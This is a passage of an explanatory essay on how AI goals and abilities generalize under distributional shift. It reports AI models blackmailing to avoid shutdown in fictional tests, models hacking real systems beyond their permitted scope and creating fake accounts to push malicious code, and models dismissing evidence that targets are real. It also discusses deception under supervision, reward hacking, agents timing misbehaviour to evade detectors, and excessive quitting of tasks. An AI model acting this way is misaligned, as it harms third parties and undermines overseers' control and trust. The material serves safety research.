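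Agents became much more likely to go for the coin when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place, and more variation helped further. The original levels already varied widely in layout and difficulty, which made the agents competent on levels they had never seen but didn't teach them to pursue the coin. Langosco and colleagues concluded that an agent needs a different sort of variety to learn the intended goal. They also said that goal misgeneralization can occur only if training is varied enough to produce robust abilities and some other goal matches the intended one in training but diverges from it later. Work on capability robustness can therefore help create the first condition.

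In another of their games, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys, though half were useless. Agents in a maze had learned to reach a yellow line. When they had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training had never shown whether color or shape mattered, so neither choice was wrong in itself.

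Researchers later found two ways to correct the CoinRun agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed the training coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and the agents learned to find coins anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that was trained only on levels with the coin at the right, then kept learning on the new levels without any reward information, and generalized correctly. Like reweighting for covariate shift, this method needs unlabeled examples from the new setting.

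Varying the right feature doesn't always work so quickly. When Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at different spots near one corner of a maze, agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear over quite a large area. Researchers also have to know which feature to vary. In CoinRun, the researchers had chosen the misleading feature themselves, but developers of general-purpose agents seldom know it in advance.

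### Whether companies pay for competence and goals alike

Customers don't care whether an agent failed because it lacked the ability or because it pursued something else, so companies have reason to correct both problems when they show up in use. The low cheating rates of some leading agents suggest that companies do invest in goal robustness when customers can see the failure. But competence is generally easier to measure than goal robustness. Krueger (2021), in *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning*, argued that benchmark scores are often a good sign of a system's capabilities but not of its alignment, because systems reach high scores in ways their designers didn't expect. A company that trains an agent on thousands of new tasks and tracks its success rate may be doing the equivalent of adding more CoinRun levels with the coin still at the right.

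Anthropic's Claude 4 models had a problem of this kind. In fictional test scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced this mainly to a gap in safety training. Almost all of that training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. This had been enough while people mostly used models for chat, but the models' good behavior did not fully carry over once they could act as agents. Kutasov and colleagues warn that developers can't assume standard safety data will still be enough, because AI companies are quickly expanding the range of environments in which they train abilities.

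Anthropic then changed its training, and Claude Opus 4.5 didn't misbehave at all on these tests. So companies will sometimes work on goal robustness, but here the work came after a test had exposed the failure. Companies improve competence in the ordinary course of making a product more useful, but they have to work on goals separately.

One commenter on Mikulik's post expected capability failures to disappear as models grow and alignment failures to get worse. If so, general progress will do much to keep abilities robust, and additional researchers should work on goals. The prediction about capability has held up fairly well, apart from weaknesses such as visual perception. The prediction about alignment is less certain. Anthropic reported better behavior in several successive generations of models, but Kutasov and colleagues had no systematic evidence on whether their methods would keep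 working as models become more capable.

### Behavior that doesn't divide into ability and goal

Using the two-dimensional picture requires inferring a system's goal, which behavior alone may not reveal. Commenters on *2-D Robustness* discussed an image classifier that mislabels a panda after someone makes tiny changes to the image. One said a classifier has no goal of its own, so this was purely a failure of capability. Another asked why it wasn't a failure of the goal "classify pandas accurately".

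A robot with the right goal may get stuck in a dead end because its route planner is poor. An observer who assumed that the robot plans perfectly would have to conclude that the dead end was its goal. The observer can explain any failure by assuming either less skill or a stranger goal. The commenters discussed a paper on this ambiguity, which found that an observer needs additional assumptions to tell goals from abilities based on behavior.

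One reply was that people usually have additional information. For example, if an agent completes a task after a small change to its instructions, it probably already had the ability. Another commenter proposed a way to measure capability robustness separately. Researchers would infer a goal from a system's behavior in the new situation, then measure how much training a fresh system needs to pursue that goal equally well. But they would have to identify the goal first, which is the step in dispute.

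Langosco and colleagues made the distinction precise with probabilities. They compared two explanations of a path τ that an agent takes. The first treats it as an attempt to achieve some goal R, and the second as the output of an unoptimized mechanism d, such as a fixed rule for turning:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × p(R), summed over possible goals,

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × p(d), summed over possible mechanisms.

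The researchers count a failure as goal misgeneralization if the system earns little of the intended reward in a new setting and the goal-based explanation makes its paths more probable. They tested the definition on a small grid, using paths they built to represent each case. It gave paths toward the wrong place a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, and random wandering about 7%. The calculation requires deciding in advance which goals are plausible, and it quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

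Even in the CoinRun agent, the part that chose actions and the part that estimated future reward learned different things, so the agent had no single wrong goal. The estimating part gave the highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, where the coin used to be, and seeing a coin made no noticeable difference to its estimates. When the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, the acting part kept moving right all 114 times the agent got there. A goal of going right therefore summarizes the agent's behavior well but describes only part of what it had learned.

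These difficulties make it hard to measure how well an agent keeps its abilities and its goals in new situations, especially for large models. There is still a practical difference between an agent that fails through incompetence and one that competently pursues the wrong goal.

### Whether a tested property persists

Critch asked how anybody can know that an operation that was safe the first 1,000 times in a controlled setting is safe to perform a million times while the setting changes. Christiano put a more general version of this question to him, about whether a tested property will hold after release, and didn't mention goals.

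Even if conditions stay the same, 1,000 trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million trials. If conditions change, the trials guarantee nothing unless something connects the old conditions to the new ones.

How much it matters to find such a connection depends on where the harm will come from. Christiano thought many people expect much of it to come from behavior that developers would have recognized as a problem if they had seen it in training. People can object to blackmail, for example, without a theory of society, and the difficulty is making sure that a model that refuses to do it in tests also refuses elsewhere. A guarantee that tested behavior will persist would help less with the failures that most worry Critch, because someone testing one system at a time might find nothing to object to.

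Christiano's formulation also covers both of Mikulik's axes, because the property could be accuracy or honesty. Under the same shift, the CoinRun agents kept one property (skill at crossing levels) and lost another (going for the coin). Progress on preserving one property therefore doesn't necessarily count as progress on preserving the other, so "OOD robustness" is too broad a category for a single score like Critch's one out of ten.

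### Deception as a change of conditions

Plaut defines alignment by behavior, whereas people commonly call an agent aligned if its true goal matches the one its designers intended. In Plaut's example, the designers want an agent to make as many paperclips as possible within legal and ethical limits, but it learns only to make as many as possible. The agent acts just as they hoped if it never has a chance to break the law, and even when it does, it may still behave well while people are watching. Calling it misaligned in these situations means appealing to an internal goal that nobody can observe directly.

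Plaut instead counts an agent as aligned in a situation if it behaves as an aligned agent would in that situation, and then asks whether the behavior generalizes. By this definition, deception is a special case of distributional shift, in which the agent behaves well under supervision and the loss of supervision triggers bad behavior. Plaut still sees a significant difference between an agent that tries to be safe and fails and one that doesn't try. Plaut intends the behavioral definition to complement talk of goals and to suggest experiments.

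On this account, an agent can behave differently when unsupervised only if its inputs contain some clue that supervision has ended. Developers can therefore look for such clues and remove them from their tests. But a more capable agent will notice subtler clues, so its behavior in tests can be a worse guide to its behavior in use.

One objection is that calling this distributional shift is true but explains little. Everything in the real world changes all the time, so the concept rules out almost nothing. If an AI system causes its first catastrophe after release, its training contained none, so the catastrophe counts as a failure under shift by definition. A model could also become intelligent enough during training to realize, without any change in its environment, that it could turn against its developers. Humans likewise became dangerous to other species because of skills and drives that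 had developed in their ancestral environment. They caused great harm when they later spread to new places, but human thinking explains much more of that harm than the move does.

A defender can reply that the concept still separates two problems with different remedies. A model that misbehaves after release may have behaved the same way in training without anybody noticing, which calls for better evaluation. Otherwise, its training probably didn't include a similar enough situation, which calls for different training. This division is useful, but it leaves "similar enough" undefined. For the CoinRun agents, a new layout was similar enough to the training levels but a moved coin wasn't, and nobody could have learned this just from knowing that both were changes. Plaut and colleagues also tried sophisticated OOD detectors, which were ineffective at spotting the moved coin. A simple rule of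 asking for help after a long time on one level did better.

An explanation based on distributional shift is informative when it names the feature whose change matters and predicts what the system will do after the change. Researchers can then alter that feature and check whether the system behaves as predicted. Recent experiments on language models allow such tests.

### Narrow training with broad effects

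In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws. The models also began to behave badly on prompts unrelated to code, an effect now known as emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. It did not occur when the training code was secure, or when the training examples presented the flawed code as educational.

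Both sets of flawed code took the models equally far from ordinary conversation, so the size of the shift can't explain why only one had this effect. The code's apparent purpose evidently mattered. A plausible explanation is that writing flawed code for a user who hasn't asked for it fits a generally harmful character, while writing it for a class doesn't. This supports the objection that shift alone explains little. It also means that a developer can unintentionally damage a model's behavior in situations far from anything in the new training data.

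Kutasov and colleagues found that good behavior can spread in a similar way. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 before and after fine-tuning it on different kinds of examples. The tests were fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Amounts are in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

| Training examples | Amount | Misaligned behavior in the tests |
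|---|---|---|
| None of those below | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same kind, but more of them | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples look least like the test. In them, a person faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, without tools or power to act. Yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test. The model trained on advice also behaved best overall in a broader automated assessment. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas similar to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude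 Opus 4.5.

How much training examples help under shift depends on the rule the model learns from them. The most similar examples therefore may not help most, though the theoretical bounds on error under shift might suggest that they would. Examples of refusing to blackmail fit the narrow rule "don't take this kind of bait" and a general concern for other people equally well. Reasoned advice on many subjects fits the narrow rule much less well.

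The advice examples were also better written. In the last step of preparing them, a model rewrote each response to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%. Using examples unlike the test therefore did not help by itself, and most of the improvement came from the explanations in the examples.

Kutasov and colleagues also think that in situations its safety training doesn't cover, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AI. It would then treat a dramatic test scenario as the beginning of a story and continue it the way such stories usually go. As this would predict, misbehavior was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs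 reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. This explanation is more useful than shift alone because it predicts both how a model will misbehave and which training will help.

### How far alignment training carries over

Other results from 2026 are mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on behalf of an Anthropic research team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

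The two findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception, so a new test could still measure the same kind of failure. Lindsey described attempts to instill a character that holds up in any situation, including ones that no benchmark covers. Kutasov and colleagues found both outcomes, since one set of examples improved behavior mainly in situations similar to the test and another improved it much more widely. They add that their methods wouldn't necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

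So researchers can influence how far good behavior carries over to new situations, but they can't yet predict it reliably. Predicting it is an out-of-distribution robustness problem, though most of the field's older work addressed accuracy. This is also close to what Christiano had in mind, because a developer who could make these predictions would know which tested properties to trust after release.

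### Simulated and real targets

In 2026, AI models acted against real people and organizations during tests of their hacking abilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

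Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity. That number can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because in most of those runs the model presumably had no access to outside systems and so couldn't have misbehaved in this way.

The incidents resemble CoinRun. In a properly isolated hacking exercise, an agent that attacks anything between it and its objective behaves exactly like one that attacks only permitted targets. The two agents behave differently when a real system is within reach. The incidents also fit a more innocent explanation, that the models aimed to attack only permitted targets but failed to recognize their situation because they relied on their instructions.

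Researchers were able to examine these explanations after an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI reported that no harm resulted. As in the other incidents, the testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking that released models have.

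AISI (2026) then replayed the situation in a simulated copy. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise did not lower the rate of attacks. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other companies behaved similarly.

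Let s be the probability that a model treats its target as simulated, a its attack rate when it does, and b its attack rate when it treats the target as real. Its overall attack rate is

s × a + (1 − s) × b.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model treats its target as not real in 90% of runs, and that it attacks in 30% of those runs and 5% of the others. It then attacks in 27.5% of all runs. If a plain statement that the target is real lowers the 90% to 20%, the overall attack rate falls to 10%. AISI saw no such fall. Either the statement did little to change whether the model treated the target as real, or the model attacked about as often either way.

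A model might reasonably doubt the statement that a person is real, because testers can write the same statement into a simulation. The targets in the replays were in fact simulated, so if the model suspected this, it was correct, even if its stated reasons were poor. This leaves some room for the innocent explanation. However, the original attacks reached real people, and the model's answers to direct questions show that it could often recognize the harm.

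If the mistaken label "simulation" were the relevant shift, correcting the label should correct the behavior, but the replay is evidence against this. A shift from answering questions to acting fits the evidence better, because the same model gave the right answer in one role and attacked in the other. Kutasov and colleagues had found a similar gap between chat and tool use in Claude 4. But this explanation still leaves open what drives the model once it acts.

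Anthropic's diagnosis in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) was poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. If this diagnosis is right, the model concludes that a target is simulated partly because it is driven to finish the task. Better evidence about the target would then have only a limited effect, because the model would find a way to dismiss it. This also blurs the division between ability and goal, since the model's goal is part of the reason it fails to recognize its situation.

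An OOD detector that correctly identifies when an agent has left its training environment offers no protection if the agent receives the warning and can find a reason to ignore it. It would be safer for the detector to trigger a safeguard outside the agent's control, such as a block on internet access.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Better training could mean that the models' goals are more robust. Awareness of the test would be a gain in ability and would make the test less informative, as in Plaut's account of supervised and unsupervised conditions. The attack rate alone can't show which explanation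 is right. Lindsey's team hopes to find out partly by examining a model's internal activity, because recent models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

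## Mistakes that cannot be undone

A developer who can't predict how a model will behave in new conditions can still release it, watch what it does and retrain it when it goes wrong. According to Christiano, this is good enough in low-stakes situations, where people care very little about any small number of decisions, so only the system's average behavior over periods much longer than retraining takes matters.

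A system that developers keep retraining on new data may behave badly for a while after a distributional shift, until it adapts. If every decision is minor, it does little harm in the meantime. Developers then don't have to anticipate the shift, and their main remaining difficulty is finding a good training objective. Christiano assumed that every decision is minor to study that difficulty separately, and he treats handling catastrophes as the other half of the alignment problem.

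### The regret bound

Regret is the difference between what a system achieves and what a better one would have achieved in its place. Christiano compares the system with an aligned model of similar ability. Let T be the number of decisions, ρ the most that one decision can cost if all later decisions are good, and k the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the latest data. The goal is to keep total regret below some constant times

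ρ × k × √T.

ρ measures the regret from each decision as if the system behaved well afterwards, so the total regret is the sum over all decisions. The square root comes from a standard theorem about learning from a stream of examples. If developers adjust a model slightly after each decision, in the direction that would have reduced its loss, its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed model by an amount that grows only with √T. The regret per decision therefore approaches zero, even though the total keeps rising.

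Suppose one decision can cost at most $10, the system makes 100 decisions before each retraining, and the constant is 1. Over a million decisions, the bound is 10 × 100 × 1,000 = $1 million, or $1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is $10 million, or 10 cents per decision.

The theorem requires a convex loss, which roughly means that small improvements always lead toward the best model. Neural networks don't meet this condition, but Christiano expected a similar bound to hold for them, relative to the best model that training can find. Developers also have to measure how good each decision was, which nobody can do exactly, since some consequences take years to appear. One commenter noted that this moves part of the problem from the model to its training signal. The model no longer has to generalize far, but whoever scores its decisions has to judge them correctly in the new conditions.

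Finally, ρ × k has to be small compared with everything at stake. This means the world's AI systems must not be able to corrupt their own training or seize resources before developers can correct them. The condition can fail even when each decision is minor, because k counts decisions and there can be many of them. If a million copies of a model each make 100 decisions a day and retraining takes a day, k is 100 million. If each decision puts up to $10 at risk, up to $1 billion could be lost before anyone can intervene.

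Christiano imagines a low-stakes world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still ruin it gradually if nobody understood the combined effect of those steps. Robustness research would do little to prevent this, because the systems would be doing what their training rewarded.

### One irreversible decision

Suppose a distributional shift causes a system to make 100 bad decisions before its developers retrain it. If each decision costs $10, the total is $1,000, which a company can treat as an ordinary expense. But if one of them irreversibly destroys civilization, retraining comes too late.

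Suppose one robustness method prevents 90 of the cheap mistakes, and another prevents only the irreversible one. On a benchmark that counts errors, the first method removes 90% of them and the second 1%. Companies will pay for the first because it saves $900 every time such a shift occurs, but it does not prevent the catastrophe.

Usually nobody knows in advance which decision will be irreversible. If a system makes 100 bad decisions, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being irreversible, the chance of catastrophe is about 1%. A method that prevents half of all bad decisions lowers it to about 0.5%. Faster retraining also helps by reducing the number of bad decisions. Ordinary robustness research therefore reduces existential risk to the extent that irreversible mistakes have the same causes as ordinary ones.

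Robustness research bears on existential risk only where it makes an irreparable catastrophe less likely between a distributional shift and the next retraining. A system has to act well the first time it meets a dangerous situation, or recognize the situation and hold back. Irreversible harm to individuals, as in the Cruise accident, is different because developers can still correct the system afterwards.

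### From safe conditions to dangerous ones

In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that developers of AI much smarter than people will face this problem in its most severe form. Developers align a model by letting it act, scoring the results and adjusting it. They can't do this with actions that would kill everyone if the model were misaligned. They therefore have to train it in conditions where it is too weak or too confined to do such harm, and its alignment has to persist in conditions where it could.

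Developers can't afford thousands of failed attempts at an enormous task in the real world, so they have to train the model in a cheaper setting, which widens the gap between training and deployment.

The training distribution includes no situations in which the model could really take over, so reweighting the training examples can't help. Developers can simulate these situations, but a capable model may recognize a simulation.

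Yudkowsky adds that greater intelligence is itself a shift, because it gives a system options it didn't have before. Some problems may appear only once a system has those options. For example, a model has to be capable enough to think of pretending to be aligned before it can do so. If deception emerges neither unusually early nor unusually late, about half of the other problems will emerge after it, when developers can no longer trust what they observe. Researchers can try to produce these later problems in the laboratory before they arise on their own. Yudkowsky agrees that this helps, provided they foresee the right problems and their solutions carry over to more intelligent systems.

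He thinks people would eventually solve alignment if they could retry after every failure, and that most of the danger comes from having only one attempt at the critical point.

If Yudkowsky is right about what this kind of system would do if it were misaligned, goal robustness is essential for anyone who builds one. His argument is less informative about how likely goal robustness is to fail. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training improves models' behavior in situations very different from the training examples, but they tested this in fictional dilemmas, where a failure harmed nobody.

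### Raising the stakes in small steps

Critics reply that developers can cross the gap gradually, giving AI systems slightly more autonomy, longer tasks and higher stakes each time, and checking the results before going further. Good behavior then has to generalize only to slightly different conditions at each step. In 2025, Anthropic described a plan of this kind, in which developers look for signs of misalignment, try to remove the cause, and repeat until the system appears well aligned. They then release it but keep monitoring it, and return to an earlier step if serious warning signs appear.

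A commenter on *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gave the standard answer that people can observe and learn from failures before the gap, but a failure after it kills the observers. Developers who cross the gap gradually still need their methods to work after it without having tested them there.

The disagreement depends on whether the risk is spread across many steps or concentrated in one. Suppose, for illustration, that a single leap from safe to dangerous conditions has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the risk of a step is proportional to its size. If developers take ten equal steps instead and can correct any failure in the first nine, only the 5% risk of the last step remains. But suppose the model behaves well only because it has no chance of taking over successfully, and that this doesn't change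 until the tenth step. Then the whole 50% risk falls on that step, and making the steps smaller would not reduce it.

Gradual deployment therefore protects well against failures that grow with task difficulty or length, but poorly against failures that occur when an opportunity arises. Abilities can also appear suddenly. A network might memorize a larger and larger multiplication table and then learn to multiply any two numbers, so a little extra training could greatly expand what it can do.

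Yudkowsky also asks what cautious developers would accomplish with moderately powerful systems before a careless competitor builds a dangerous one. One answer is that the systems could help with safety research, regulation and monitoring. A commenter on *The Problem* thought three years of work with nearly human-level AI would make an AI takeover about three times less likely.

How developers have handled smaller problems is some evidence of how they would handle a fatal one. As a commenter on *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* pointed out, a team that notices and fixes three problems in a row has shown that it fails to anticipate problems. A team that had prevented every low-stakes problem would give more reason for hope. By this standard, the hacking incidents of 2026 are a bad sign, because models entered real systems before anyone corrected the problem. Claude 4's blackmail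 is less worrying, because tests in fictional scenarios exposed it.

### Asking a mentor

When developers expect shifts they can't train for, they can try to make an agent recognize unfamiliar situations and then ask for help, stop, or switch to a safe fallback. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves conditions under which asking can work.

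At each step in their model, an agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Let μ₁ be the probability that the first action avoids catastrophe, μ₂ the same probability for the second action if the first went well, and so on. The chance of getting through all T steps is

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Regret is this product for the mentor minus the product for the agent. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from what the mentor does when asked.

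A bound that grows with the square root of the number of decisions, like Christiano's, would be useless here because it could allow 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions. If each mistake had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent that made all 1,000 would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues therefore want total regret to approach zero while the agent asks for help with a shrinking share of decisions.

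They assume that an agent can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. If it is in situation x and copies what the mentor would do in situation x′, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the chance under the mentor's own choice by at most

L × ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations and L is a constant. This assumption, which they call local generalization, rules out cases in which a tiny difference makes a safe action disastrous.

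Even with this assumption, no method works in general. In the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions and sets the right action in each one independently, so asking in one region reveals nothing about the others. The agent therefore has to guess in most regions, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up.

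A guarantee is possible if the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, a standard measure of how hard rules are to learn from a stream of examples, unless the situations are spread out instead of concentrated on a few points. In that case, a finite VC dimension, a weaker requirement, is enough.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate rule and usually follows a rule chosen at random according to the weights. Occasionally it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every rule that disagrees with the answer, which keeps mistakes rare. It also asks before taking any action that it has not seen the mentor take in a similar enough situation, which limits how dangerous any mistake can be.

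If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on total regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on the share of steps that include a question shrinks as T^(−1/(4n+2)). The next table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Steps (T) | Bound on regret | Bound on share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 million | 52% | 72% |
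| 10 | 10^42 | 1% | 10% |

These are upper limits, and an agent might do much better. But most real situations take far more than ten numbers to describe, so the theorem supports the general strategy but doesn't certify any practical system. Plaut says the algorithm isn't meant for deployment, partly because it needs exact distances between situations.

The guarantee also ensures only that the agent is about as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists. A doctor can fill this role for a robotic surgeon, but perhaps nobody could for an AI system whose work no human understands.

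*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward and whose actions permanently change their surroundings. The agent's regret per step approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help.

Plaut describes another theorem, for agents that have nobody to ask. Such an agent has a safe fallback that earns no reward, such as doing nothing. It acts in situations close to its training, learns where acting earns reward, and uses the fallback in very unfamiliar situations. The proof assumes that rewards don't drop suddenly as situations become less familiar, and that conditions stop changing once the agent is in use. It also assumes that a safe fallback exists, but pulling over, the fallback in the Cruise accident, turned out to be unsafe.

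### Detectors that ask too late

An agent can ask for help in time only if it notices that something is unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on CoinRun, using an agent that had learned to run to the right-hand wall and ignore the coin. A mentor agent, trained with the coin in random places, supplied the next move whenever the first agent asked.

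Some detectors made the agent ask a question when it was unsure which move to make. These improved its results, but it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Other detectors checked for anomalies in the game image or in the agent's internal representation of it. None of the detectors clearly beat asking at random moments, which produced some questions early in the level.

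The researchers then trained two detectors on the new levels, which developers could rarely do in practice. The detector given the game image triggered a request for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it was absent. The detector given only the agent's internal representation triggered requests less often when the coin was present than when it was absent. It had learned to trigger them near ledges, where coins often were. The agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, so a detector that relied on its internal state could not detect the coin.

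In later CoinRun experiments that Plaut reports, the mentor took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. Elaborate OOD detectors did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Two simple rules did best. One made the agent ask when it had little confidence in its next move. The other gave it a small fixed chance of asking at every step, so it was more likely to ask in longer levels. With a 1% chance per step, for example, the agent has a 39% chance of having asked by step 50 and a 95% chance by step 300.

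The time-based rule worked only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall killed the agent, an agent that asked only after a long delay would often ask too late. Plaut suggests testing this case. A language model might recognize a misplaced coin more easily than a small game-playing network, but it could miss some other feature that its training never made relevant. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) offers a more varied benchmark, in which agents have to decide when to hand over control in changed environments without having worked with an expert during training.

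### Agents that can quit

Language-model agents can also stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 tasks with simulated tools, such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. The users' requests were harmless but left out important details. In one illustration, a user asks an agent to give Alice Smith delivery access, and the agent must ask which person the user means or risk letting in the wrong one.

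Each model did the tasks with ordinary instructions, then when told that it could quit, and when told that it must quit in certain cases, such as when it couldn't rule out negative consequences. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Allowing agents to quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. Requiring them to quit in the listed cases raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03.

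The averages conceal large differences between models. The table compares ordinary instructions with the strict ones.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks it quit under strict instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
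| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of tasks but lost almost no helpfulness, probably because it would have handled many of them badly anyway. The simulation was designed to make agents fail. Most tasks in ordinary work are safe, so quitting might reduce helpfulness more there, and a company would struggle to sell an agent that refused so many of its customers' requests.

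The experiment also doesn't show that the option to quit caused the improvement. The strict instructions told agents to think about harm, which might have made them more careful even without that option. Plaut, who took part in the study, plans to test this separately. Still, the instructions are only a few sentences, and anyone can add them to an agent's prompt. They don't make the agent more capable, so they are unlikely to speed up AI development much.

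### Systems that would not ask

Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably hide its uncertainty and avoid asking for help, but intends the approach as part of training, before an agent has settled on a wrong goal. Developers would design the agent to be uncertain about its objective, which would give it a reason to ask. But if the agent becomes confident of a wrong objective in new conditions, it no longer has that reason.

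In the mentor theorems, a fixed algorithm determines when the agent asks the mentor for help, and the agent can't override it. Quitting in a language model is instead a learned behavior, which has to generalize like any other. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under instructions that required it to, and Mythos 5's attacks often contradicted its own answers about harm.

A detector that can block actions from outside doesn't need the agent's cooperation, so it protects against an agent that is overconfident or careless. It is less effective against one that waits for an opportunity, because that agent can choose a moment that looks ordinary.

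Another safeguard is to require human approval for every irreversible action, however familiar the situation looks. People then have to recognize which actions are irreversible. In a scenario Yudkowsky describes, an AI sends orders to commercial laboratories and persuades someone to combine the products, which turn out to be the first stage of a weapon. Each message could look like routine business to the person approving it.

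## AI models that train and check other AI models

People can't review every action of a system that makes millions of decisions, so developers have other AI models do much of the reviewing. These overseer models score, train or check another model. To build a common kind, the reward model, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the reward model to predict such choices. They then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

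This training creates a distributional shift of its own. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the main model starts to produce answers that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data, so the reward model's good record on that data no longer guarantees much. Training also pushes the main model toward answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. In an example from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. This error does little harm while few answers apologize, but training on those scores rewards the main model for apologizing all the time. The training process thus acts like the opponent in adversarial robustness, who picks the distribution on which a system does worst.

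### Rising scores and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model is optimized against an AI overseer. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models as overseers. They then optimized language models against these overseers with reinforcement learning or with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the overseer picks one. With both methods, the overseer's score kept rising, while the large reward model's score, which they treated as the true score, rose and then fell.

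The gain in true score, R, followed simple formulas:

R = d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n sampling,

R = d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning.

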